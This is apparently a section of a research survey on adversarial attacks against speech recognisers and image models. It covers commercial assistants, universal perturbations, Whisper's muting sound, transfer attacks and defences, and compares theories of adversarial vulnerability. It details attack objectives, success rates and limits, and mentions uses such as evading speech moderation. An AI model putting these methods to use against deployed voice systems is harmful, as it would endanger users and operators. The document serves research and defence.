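Half a metre and 1.5 metres are short distances for a living room, but *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites an attack that worked at up to six metres, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. The paper's own method combines a model of hearing with randomly sampled rooms.

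### Commercial assistants

An attacker can't compute gradients through a commercial assistant, so Yuan's group played songs made to attack Kaldi through loudspeakers to several phones running iFLYTEK Input, a voice-typing app. The app recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time but never recognised "airplane mode on". It also recognised "open the door" from a YouTube video played half a metre away and from an FM broadcast. These were targeted black-box attacks through the air, but they used the same loud perturbations.

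Members of the group then attacked commercial systems directly. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a general attack on black-box devices, and its web page lists Google Home, Google Assistant, Siri, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana among the targets. The attack uses the confidence scores that some online speech services return. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports that the attack takes about 1,500 queries and succeeds around 50% of the time on audio files. For physical playback it gives only "<100%", so the attack's reliability on a real device is unclear.

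The 2021 paper's own attack, Occam, needs only the final transcript. It succeeded every time against online services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and others, with an average SNR of 14.2 dB, but that test did not play the audio through loudspeakers. A second version, NI-Occam, is for voice-controlled devices and works without querying the target.

None of these tests showed an attack that was targeted, inaudible, black-box and played through the air at once. *Devil's Whisper* comes closest, but it claims only that people take the recordings for normal music, which is weaker than claiming they can't hear a change. The web page also warns that the commands are easier to understand once a listener knows what they are, and suggests trying the samples on someone who doesn't. Even so, an attacker may only need a recording that passes for normal music.

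### Newer speech models

Two attacks from June 2026 target more recent recognisers, but neither is designed to produce a chosen phrase. Xie and colleagues attacked Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before training on transcripts, and raised its word error rate on audiobook recordings from about 2% to 35.6%. They kept the SNR at 20 dB or above, which limits the noise to 1% of the speech's power but doesn't make it inaudible. Some of Schönherr and colleagues' examples averaged 21.8 dB, and listeners usually still preferred the originals.

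In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert speech into another network's internal features, change those features by at most 10% of their overall size, and rebuild the audio with a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features. The attack adds no noise to the recording itself. It raised the word error rate of the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser, from 4.75% to 75.43%.

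To keep the speech natural, their loss penalises abrupt changes between frames and energy above 6,000 Hz, both relative to the original. This should remove some unpleasant artefacts, but it doesn't model masking, and an audible change at 3,000 Hz could incur little penalty. Peak level and SNR wouldn't be much use here either, because the vocoder regenerates the entire waveform and can shift it in ways that are numerically large but inaudible.

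The main results of both papers come from recordings fed directly to the models, so they don't show whether the attacks would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. The 2018 playback tests don't settle that for newer models either. Xie and colleagues point out that each generation of recognisers decodes speech differently, and that a weakness found in one may not exist in the next.

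## 2018–2026: universal and transferable audio attacks, and defences for speech recognition

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech left open questions about universal perturbations, transfer and defences. Researchers have since worked on all three, but they have mostly considered attackers who want any wrong transcript, which is easier to produce than a chosen phrase.

### One perturbation for many recordings

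Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) adapted universal perturbations from image classifiers to Mozilla's DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*. Their attack is untargeted, and they counted it as successful only if turning the original transcript into the new one took more character edits than half the original's length. For example, "test sentence" has 13 characters, so a successful attack requires at least seven edits.

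Like the image version, the algorithm goes through a set of training examples and adds a small change r to the universal perturbation δ whenever δ doesn't yet fool the network. The image version finds r with DeepFool, which doesn't carry over directly to speech because every frame has its own class boundaries. Neekhara's group instead used gradient-sign steps to lower c·‖r‖₂² − CTC(x + δ + r, y), where x is the recording and y is its original transcript.

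The finished perturbation lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker cuts it to the length of the recording. Neekhara and colleagues computed it from 5,000 recordings and tested it on new ones. They also tried the same perturbations on a recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different architecture:

| Peak relative to the recording | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
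| −36 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| −32 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| −30 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

At −32 dB the perturbation's peak is about 2.4% of the recording's, close to the 2.8% that Carlini and Wagner needed to produce a chosen phrase in one recording. DeepSpeech made far fewer errors with random noise of the same size. There is no such comparison for WaveNet, so some of its errors at −30 dB may occur simply because the perturbation is louder.

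This showed that universal perturbations exist for speech, but not that they can produce a chosen phrase. According to *DUAP* (2026), Zong and colleagues later developed universal perturbations that force specific transcripts. A nine-second perturbation has to start when the speech does, which is hard to time when playing it in a room. In 2020, Li and colleagues designed short perturbations that don't need to line up with the speech.

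### A sound that stops Whisper

Whisper writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the audio and the tokens already written. Special tokens at the start mark the language and the task, and Whisper stops when it outputs an end-of-text token. An attacker therefore only has to make Whisper output that token first to produce an empty transcript.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that would cause this when played before any speech. If a is the sound and xⱼ the j-th training recording, the attack solves

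maximise Σⱼ log P(first token is end-of-text | a followed by xⱼ) over a, subject to ‖a‖∞ ≤ 0.02

The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and the speech after it stays exactly as it was. Its energy spreads fairly evenly over all frequencies, so it probably sounds like a brief burst of quiet static. Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on 2,939 audiobook recordings. These are the shares of recordings that got an empty transcript:

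| Size | Parameters | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% |

The experiments did not include the large model, which has 1.55 billion parameters. Among the models tested, size made little difference to the attack, but shortening the sound weakened it fastest on the larger ones. A random sound of the same length had no effect on any of them.

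The attack's few failures were mostly on long recordings. For the multilingual medium model, the recordings on which it failed averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the rest. The attack still cut their transcripts to 25 words on average, almost entirely by making the model omit words.

The same sounds muted over 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers reading aloud. They were less reliable when Whisper translated foreign speech into English. The tiny model still gave an empty output for at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but the medium model did so for only 10.5% of the French recordings and 50.7% of the German ones. Raina and colleagues describe the sound as an acoustic version of the end-of-text marker, but the translation results suggest that, at least in larger models, it works that way mainly in the setting where the attacker trained it.

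This is technically a targeted attack, since the attacker wants one particular transcript, but that transcript is empty, and Carlini and Wagner had already found silence the easiest target. The attack cannot put words into the transcript. An attacker could use it to get hate speech past an automatic moderator, and a speaker could use it to keep a private call from being transcribed.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the sound harder to notice. On the English-only tiny and small models, they could lower the maximum amplitude from 0.02 to about 0.005, or shorten the sound to about 0.4 seconds, and still mute most recordings. They then relaxed the goal to partial suppression. The new objective raises the average probability of the end-of-text marker over the first several positions instead of requiring it to come first, so Whisper may write a few words before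 it stops.

The relaxed attack suppressed more words than the original on the tiny model but fewer on the small one. On recordings whose transcripts normally averaged 123 words, the tiny model output an average of 22 words under the original attack and two under the relaxed one, while the small model output seven and 69. Wong and Shen say that training for the small model didn't converge, and they ran most experiments only once. They call the evidence for partial suppression promising, which is a fair description of the results for only one of the two models.

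### Transfer to other recognisers

The muting sounds don't carry over from one Whisper model to another. In Wong and Shen's tests, a sound made for the small model muted none of the recordings on the tiny model, and a sound made for the tiny model also failed on the small one. Raina and colleagues could make a sound that worked on several models, but only by training it on all of them.

This fits what others had found for optimised attacks on speech. *SoK* (2020), a survey by Hadi Abdullah and colleagues, reports that most attack papers hadn't tested transfer, and that those that had tested it mostly failed to achieve it. Attacks that used signal processing instead of optimising against one network could transfer. According to Xie and colleagues, Abdullah's group found in 2022 that targeted examples were unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

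Researchers disagree about the reason. One possibility is that an example transfers only between recognisers with very similar architectures, settings and training data. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the robustness of the example may matter more, and that the examples in Abdullah's tests may have been too closely fitted to DeepSpeech. It cites *CommanderSong*, which added random noise during optimisation and got some commands to transfer from Kaldi to iFLYTEK's app. Those perturbations were also very loud, which may partly explain why they transferred.

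Targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones, probably in part because the second recogniser must output every character of the attacker's chosen phrase. If it outputs each character correctly 90% of the time, independently, a 20-character phrase comes out right only 12% of the time. An attacker who only wants errors would count nearly all of those transcripts as successes.

Untargeted perturbations transfer between some recognisers. Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj had already shown that added noise could make Whisper transcribe incorrectly. In 2023, with Abdullah, they reported perturbations that transfer between self-supervised models, which are trained on unlabelled speech before any transcripts. Xie and colleagues found the same with two such models, Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Perturbations that raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate to 35.6% also raised HuBERT's from about 2%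 to 19.1%. The effect was weaker for perturbations made on HuBERT, which raised its error rate to 21.2% and Wav2Vec 2.0's to 12.0%.

The same perturbations had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks made without access to it: two versions of their own attack, one made on each self-supervised model; a version given the upcoming words; and a universal perturbation. Whisper's word error rate was about 4% without an attack and never more than 5.3% with one. To explain this, they note that Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT take in the raw waveform and label each frame separately, while Whisper starts from a spectrogram and uses the surrounding words to choose the next one. They add that Whisper processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, and these attacks altered only three.

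They conclude that the gap comes from the type of recogniser, not the attack. That goes a little too far, because none of the four attacks used a model like Whisper to make its perturbations. Whisper is not robust in general, since Liao and colleagues raised the small version's error rate from 4.75% to 61.06% using ordinary PGD with access to its weights.

Attacks transfer best when the target was fine-tuned from the model the attacker holds. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the resulting weights secret, but this secrecy evidently protects very little. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks with Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech and four public models, two of them versions of Whisper. They made untargeted perturbations on the public model without querying the private one. No sample changed by more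 than about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or more. The private models' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the attack still worked after as much as 1,000 hours of further training.

### Attacking speech as it happens

Most of these attacks need the finished recording. To disrupt the transcription of a live conversation, an attacker has to play the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. A universal perturbation avoids this problem but can't adapt to what the speaker is saying.

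Xie and colleagues tried to guess the words instead. Their attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 has four steps:

1. Listen to the first one to four seconds, without interfering.
2. Transcribe them, and have a language model, Llama 3 8B, continue the text by up to 15 tokens.
3. Pass the sound, the transcript and the guess to a small network that produces three seconds of perturbation.
4. Scale the perturbation to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and add it to the next three seconds of speech.

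They trained the small network in advance to raise Wav2Vec 2.0's CTC loss, so the attack needs the recogniser's weights during training. It is untargeted. The table compares it with several controls, all after one second of listening. The figures are word error rates over the whole recording, in per cent:

| Attack | No delay | One-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| With the language model's guess | 35.63 | 18.89 |
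| Same network, no text at all | 15.15 | 14.52 |
| Earlier live attack, sound only | 12.23 | 5.34 |
| Universal perturbation | 17.37 | 17.21 |
| With the recogniser's transcript of the coming words | 23.53 | 21.42 |
| PGD with the whole recording | 17.01 | 14.58 |

White noise at the same level changed the error rate by less than 0.2 points, so the errors don't come from noise drowning out the speech.

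The 35.63% result applies only if the computation takes no time. In practice it took 0.66 seconds on average, nearly all of it for the language model, so the second column is more realistic. In that column, the attack is less than two points better than a universal perturbation, which the attacker can prepare in advance. With the one-second delay, the averages across the four listening times are 17.0% with the guess and 12.2% for the universal perturbation. The version without text doesn't need a language model, and it averaged 15.6% with no delay. Guessing therefore has only a small practical advantage on this hardware, though a faster language model would increase it.

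Two of the controls also give reason to doubt that the attack works by anticipating the speaker. With no delay, a network given the speaker's actual next words did worse than one given a guess. The control without text removes both the guess and the transcript of the words already spoken, so it can't show which of the two helped. Xie and colleagues conclude only that having a text input helps and that the guess needn't be right.

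PGD's low score more likely shows that the test was weak than that the network's attack is remarkable. PGD had access to the whole recording and the correct transcript, under the same noise limit, so it could have produced nearly any perturbation that the network did, but it did not find one as good in 40 steps. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how much damage is possible at 20 dB.

### Filters, votes and adversarial training

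Researchers have tried many of the same defences for speech recognition as for image classifiers. The simplest is to change the sound before transcribing it. Wong and Shen tested two such changes against the muting sound on the tiny model. Mu-law compression, a telephone technique that stores quiet sounds more finely than loud ones, made no difference. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, weakened the attack most when its cutoff was about 6,500 to 7,000 Hz.

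They didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could restrict the sound to frequencies the filter keeps, much as Yakura and Sakuma restricted theirs to frequencies that loudspeakers reproduce well. A filter also has a gradient, so the attack can optimise through it, just as it can through room echoes.

A consistency check looks for a mismatch between parts of a recording. The defender transcribes the first half on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In ordinary speech the two should nearly agree, whereas a perturbation optimised over the whole recording may not produce the first half of the attacker's phrase when the second half is missing. The obvious adaptive attack adds a second loss, for the shorter recording:

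loss(x + δ, t) + loss(first half of x + δ, first half of t)

If the defender cuts the recording at a random point, the attacker can average over many cuts. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach in 2017 to attack image classifiers and their detectors together.

Randomized smoothing is harder to apply to speech than to images because it relies on a majority vote across noisy copies of the input. If a recogniser gets each of ten words right in 90% of the copies, independently, the complete correct transcript appears in only 35% of them, short of a majority even though each word has one. Smoothing a recogniser therefore requires combining transcripts word by word, even when they differ in length. Olivier and Raj proposed a sequential version of smoothing for speech in 2021. Adding noise alone does little to stop an attacker who expects it, as Carlini and Wagner's louder examples had shown.

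Liao and colleagues compared several defences on the small version of Whisper. AudioPure uses a generative model to clean the sound, WaveGuard transforms it, and PVP Vote takes a vote. VMI-FGSM is an iterated gradient-sign attack designed to transfer. "Feature attack" is their own method, which changes the features that another network computes from the speech and rebuilds the audio with a vocoder. The figures are word error rates on English audiobooks, in per cent:

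| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting sound | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 61.06 | 78.84 | 99.52 | 75.43 |
| Adversarial training | 5.72 | 8.69 | 30.29 | 6.11 | 71.26 |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45 | 16.28 | 42.04 | 7.52 | 68.39 |
| WaveGuard | 6.76 | 15.47 | 55.36 | 7.62 | 57.03 |
| AudioPure | 6.17 | 8.38 | 42.38 | 6.80 | 70.86 |
| PVP Vote | 4.80 | 45.62 | 78.34 | 79.52 | 78.60 |

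Adversarial training appears to work very well against PGD and the muting sound, and three other versions of the training gave similar results. But Liao and colleagues made every example on the undefended model before testing it on the defended ones, so none of these attacks is adaptive. The 8.69% error rate may mean that the model is robust, or only that a perturbation fitted to one set of weights doesn't transfer to another. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also did much better on transferred examples than under direct attack. The same caution applies to the figures for the filters and AudioPure.

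### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

The feature attack in the last column differs from the others because it got past most of the defences without any knowledge of them. It is also untargeted. The error rate stayed between 67% and 71% with the four kinds of adversarial training. On Mandarin recordings, the character error rate was about 66% with each kind, compared with 72% without a defence.

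Because rebuilding speech from features with a vocoder could itself cause recognition errors, Liao and colleagues ran the process without the loss term that attacks the recogniser. The error rate was 6.6%, so the vocoder accounts for very few of the errors in the full attack.

The adversarially trained models had trained on small changes to the samples, and the rebuilt audio can lie far outside that limit. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training failed against the changes it was designed to resist. Defenders still have a problem, though, because attackers have no reason to stay within the limit.

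Ten volunteers judged 86% of 100 pairs of original and altered recordings to be indistinguishable. When they transcribed the altered recordings, their word error rate was 5.47%, which is convincing evidence that the words remained clear. The 86% figure is weaker evidence that the alterations were hard to hear, because every pair contained an altered recording, so a volunteer who tended to answer "no difference" would have raised the score without listening closely.

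The attack also transferred between types of model, which Xie and colleagues' attack had failed to do, though in the opposite direction. Examples made on the small version of Whisper gave error rates of 39.8% on HuBERT, 42.1% on Wav2Vec 2.0 and 53.0% on the large version of Whisper. The attack alters features from WavLM, which learns from unlabelled speech as HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 do, and this may partly explain the transfer to those two models. In a small test with 100 sentences from three speakers, altered recordings played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a phone's microphone still had an error rate of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for the originals.

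### Protecting a model with a public ancestor

Nafez and colleagues sought to protect a private recogniser only from perturbations made on the public model it came from, a narrower goal than full robustness. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the current weights at every step, left the error rate too high for practical use. They suggest that this method is stricter than necessary because it trains the recogniser to resist every small change, when the attacker can find only some of them.

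So they trained on perturbations made against the public model, whose weights stay fixed. For small changes under an L∞ limit, the difference between the two methods is easy to write down. If g is the private model's input gradient and g₀ the public model's, ordinary adversarial training tries to lower

loss + ε·Σᵢ |gᵢ|

while the new method tries to lower

loss + ε·Σᵢ gᵢ·sign(g₀ᵢ)

Suppose a recording has two samples, g is (0.5, −0.5), and both entries of g₀ are positive. A perturbation made on the public model moves both samples up, and its effects on the private model's loss cancel. The second sum is therefore zero, and training has nothing left to correct. But someone who knew g would raise the loss by ε by moving the first sample up and the second down.

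They also added a penalty on the distance between the public model's internal representation of the clean recording and the private model's representation of the attacked one. They then tested the defence against an attacker who knows the whole procedure but can't see the private weights or data. This attacker starts from the same public model, applies the same defence with other recordings, and uses the resulting model to make perturbations. Those perturbations still transferred to the private model, and the defence gave only limited protection.

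Their final version, TransferBreaker, therefore also trains on perturbations that combine the gradients of the public and private models. Nafez and colleagues report that this substantially improves resistance to the adaptive attack but somewhat reduces resistance to the simpler one. With the full defence, perturbations made on the public model produce an average word error rate of 27.8% instead of 92.6%, still well above the 16.4% that undefended private models had without an attack. The 27.8% figure is for an attacker who uses the public model unchanged, not one who has copied the defence.

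## Which explanation fits all three tasks

Since 2014, researchers have proposed at least five causes of adversarial examples. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers or artificial data, so we can use speech recognition and segmentation to test the proposals on tasks they weren't designed to explain.

### What the linear account leaves out

The linear account of 2014 assumes that a network is nearly linear over a distance of ε and that its input has so many coordinates that tiny changes to all of them add up to a large change in the output. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that vulnerability doesn't follow from these assumptions. If a larger image has the same mix of weights and pixel values, its unaltered score w·x also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the attacker's change is no bigger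 relative to the score.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. Fooling a linear support vector machine on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. This is a weak test, since enlarging an image adds pixels but few new patterns for the classifier to use, and a detailed photograph might contain more of them.

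They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is all black or all white. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel on the right a weight of about 1. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and at that point people can't tell the class either.

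A perturbation of at most ε can change a linear model's answer only if ε‖w‖₁ is larger than the margin, the gap between the score and the threshold. Here ‖w‖₁ is about 5,000 and the margin is about 2,500, so the attacker needs an ε of about 0.5. With twice as many pixels, both numbers would double and the required ε would stay the same. Local linearity therefore implies vulnerability only with a third premise, that the weights are large compared with the margin.

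Whether linearity is the main cause in trained deep networks is a separate, empirical question. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units replace negative values with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, and its gradient changes when a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every region along a straight line between two images. They followed the line from a test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and compared it with the line to a version with a random change of the same size.

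The FGSM line crossed many regions, usually more than the random line did. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. This contradicts the premise that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region, but it doesn't affect the algebra for linear models.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear account could hold without a premise this strong, because the gradient could stay roughly constant across many regions. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found a mean error of over 250%.

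That still doesn't rule out near-linear behaviour along the attack direction, although this is an inference, not a point they make. FGSM depends on the slope in one direction, not the whole gradient. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) at the original image and (4, −2) further along. The change is three times as long as the first gradient, but the slope in FGSM's direction is 2 in both places. The nearly straight logits Carlini and Wagner measured are therefore compatible with a gradient that changes a lot.

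They also found that adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear regions for the same change in input, so the robust networks were the more linear ones. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". A linear network can be robust if its slope is gentle. Linearity is therefore probably not the main cause, though it helps explain why attacks that take a single gradient step so often work.

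### A boundary that tilts towards the data

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, ordinary images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Training fixes the boundary between classes in directions where the images vary, but hardly constrains it where they don't. The boundary can therefore tilt until it runs very close to the images while still labelling nearly all of them correctly. A small change in one of the poorly constrained directions then moves an image across the boundary.

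Suppose one class lies at x₁ = −1 and the other at x₁ = 1, and x₂ is always within 0.001 of zero. The rules x₁ > 0 and x₁ + 20x₂ > 0 both classify every point correctly. However, a point must move a distance of about 1 to cross the first boundary and only about 0.05 to cross the second.

In their experiments, overfitting caused the tilt. They replaced 5% of the black-or-white images with pure noise and retrained the classifier. With regularisation, its weights stayed close to the difference between the average images of the two classes. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every noise image, its weights turned almost at right angles to that difference, and barely visible changes fooled it. Reducing regularisation also increased the tilt on the MNIST digits.

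The claim that the same thing happens in deep networks was only a hypothesis, and they admitted they didn't know how to regularise such networks effectively. Tilting also can't account for adversarial examples that are ordinary inputs, because it places adversarial examples outside the region that the data occupy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises the same objection, citing a finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist within that region.

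### Errors are close to everything in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used artificial data so they would know exactly which inputs were ordinary. The two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But when they ran PGD from points on a sphere and kept every step on that sphere, they found misclassified points an average of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

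Their explanation needs only two premises. The model misclassifies some fixed share of the sphere, however small, and in many dimensions any set with a fixed share of the surface comes close to nearly every point. It follows that most points have an error nearby. If p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

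whatever the model. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises it only to 0.21. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, so on this data a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

The theorem explains why errors are nearby, but not why the network makes errors at all. A network with quadratic units, trained on the same amount of data, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for the spheres.

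Real data may also lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes later theorems showing that even a perfect classifier must have adversarial examples if the inputs spread widely enough over a hypercube, but need not have them if each class is sufficiently concentrated.

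The CIFAR-10 results also indirectly suggest that ordinary image classifiers are much more fragile than their error rates require. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network made more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinary network but was far more robust. If the ordinary network had already been close to a limit set by its error rate, a less accurate network couldn't have been more robust.

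### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In 2019 a group at MIT proposed that the fault lies partly in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from the image, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

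average of y·f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average of [ min of y·f(x + δ) over allowed δ ] > 0

A feature for which y·f(x) averages 0.3 is useful. But if a small perturbation lowers that value by 1 on every image, the average becomes −0.7, and the feature indicates the wrong class.

One explanation is that ordinary datasets contain many useful features that aren't robust, and that networks learn to rely on them because training rewards using anything that predicts the label. Attackers can then reverse these features. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

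To test this, they built a training set in which only the fragile features were any use:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

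These labels would look wrong to a person because they have almost nothing to do with the visible objects. Yet the new network classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. In another version, all images of the same class received the same wrong label, which made the visible object misleading as well as useless.

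This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. It also counts against overfitting as the general explanation, because chance patterns in one training set wouldn't help with new images.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image so that it kept only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

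Some adversarial examples don't fit this explanation. Nakkiran constructed ones that don't use fragile features, so a network trained on them learns nothing that helps with ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, but reply that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful fragile features exist and nothing stops networks from using them. Even if fragile features are enough to cause vulnerability, how much of it they cause remains an open question.

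### Too many features in too few dimensions

Two papers from 2025 look inside the network. They assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this packing superposition. With directions vᵢ and activations aᵢ, and with every direction of length 1, the network reads feature j as

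aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the total amount that other active features add to a target feature because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features together. For example, if 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target. This arithmetic resembles that of the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

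In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks to compress an input into m dimensions and then identify which of k classes it contained the most evidence for. They compared the perturbations found by PGD with those calculated from the overlaps between the classes' directions. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When m equalled k, the networks kept these directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

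The same networks allowed a controlled test of whether attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in the training data were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

They then narrowed the last layer before the class scores in image classifiers. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they took every class except the original and the target, and compared how much the attack pushed the image towards that class with how much the class overlapped with the direction of attack. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but only 0.16 when it had 10, which is enough to give each class its own direction. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also have enough dimensions for ten classes and are still easy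 to fool, so overlap between classes in the last layer can't be the main cause of their vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that packing is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that their tests on deep networks measure interference in the final classification layer, not between features recovered from earlier layers. Those earlier layers may pack many more features than there are classes, but the team has only preliminary results for them.

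Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that packing may be the primary cause. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they increased packing by making the features rarer in the data, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. But vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of packing.

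In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness but could not change packing or measure it directly. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. These worked better on adversarially trained networks, and Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of a reason other than reduced packing. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* suggests another possible reason. It finds that the inputs a robust network recognises as a given concept can vary along far fewer dimensions. Simpler representations could be easier to rebuild even if the network packed its features just as tightly. Packing is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence that it is the main one is still weak.

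### Applying the accounts to speech and segmentation

The table compares the five accounts with three earlier results. Carlini and Wagner argued that the failure of FGSM on speech counts against the linear account. The other entries are inferences from the premises of each account, not claims by the people who proposed it.

| Account | One FGSM step doesn't produce a chosen phrase | Chosen phrases rarely transfer between recognisers | One perturbation works on many street scenes |
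|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Conflicts | Conflicts | Predicts it |
| Boundary tilting | No prediction | Fits if recognisers overfit differently | Fits if the neglected directions are shared |
| High-dimensional geometry | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Fragile features | No prediction | Conflicts unless recognisers learn different features | Fits |
| Feature packing | Fits if interference builds up over layers | Fits if recognisers arrange features differently | Fits |

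None of the accounts clearly predicts all three results. Feature packing fits them best, but partly because it is so flexible. Nobody in these studies measured how speech recognisers arrange their features, so the account could have fit strong transfer just as well.

If a speech recogniser were linear over the whole distance to a targeted example, one step in the right direction would be enough. FGSM takes only one step and fails to produce targeted examples for speech, so the recogniser is not linear over that distance. Linearity could still contribute to untargeted errors, which one step can produce in both speech and images.

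Feature packing may explain why more steps help. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference in one layer creates false features, which then interfere with more features in the next. In the last stage of ResNet18, FGSM increased the number of active features by only 2%, while PGD made it 2.8 times as large. A long phrase in speech recognition may need a similar gradual build-up, but this is extrapolated from an image classifier.

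Weak targeted transfer does little to distinguish the five explanations, because under any of them small differences between recognisers could stop a perturbation from producing the exact target phrase. The untargeted results are more informative. Perturbations transferred well from public recognisers to their fine-tuned private versions, but hardly at all from Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT to Whisper. We would expect this pattern if transfer depends on shared features or on a shared arrangement of them. The 2014 idea that all networks resemble one linear classifier doesn't explain why recognisers trained on similar speech should differ so much.

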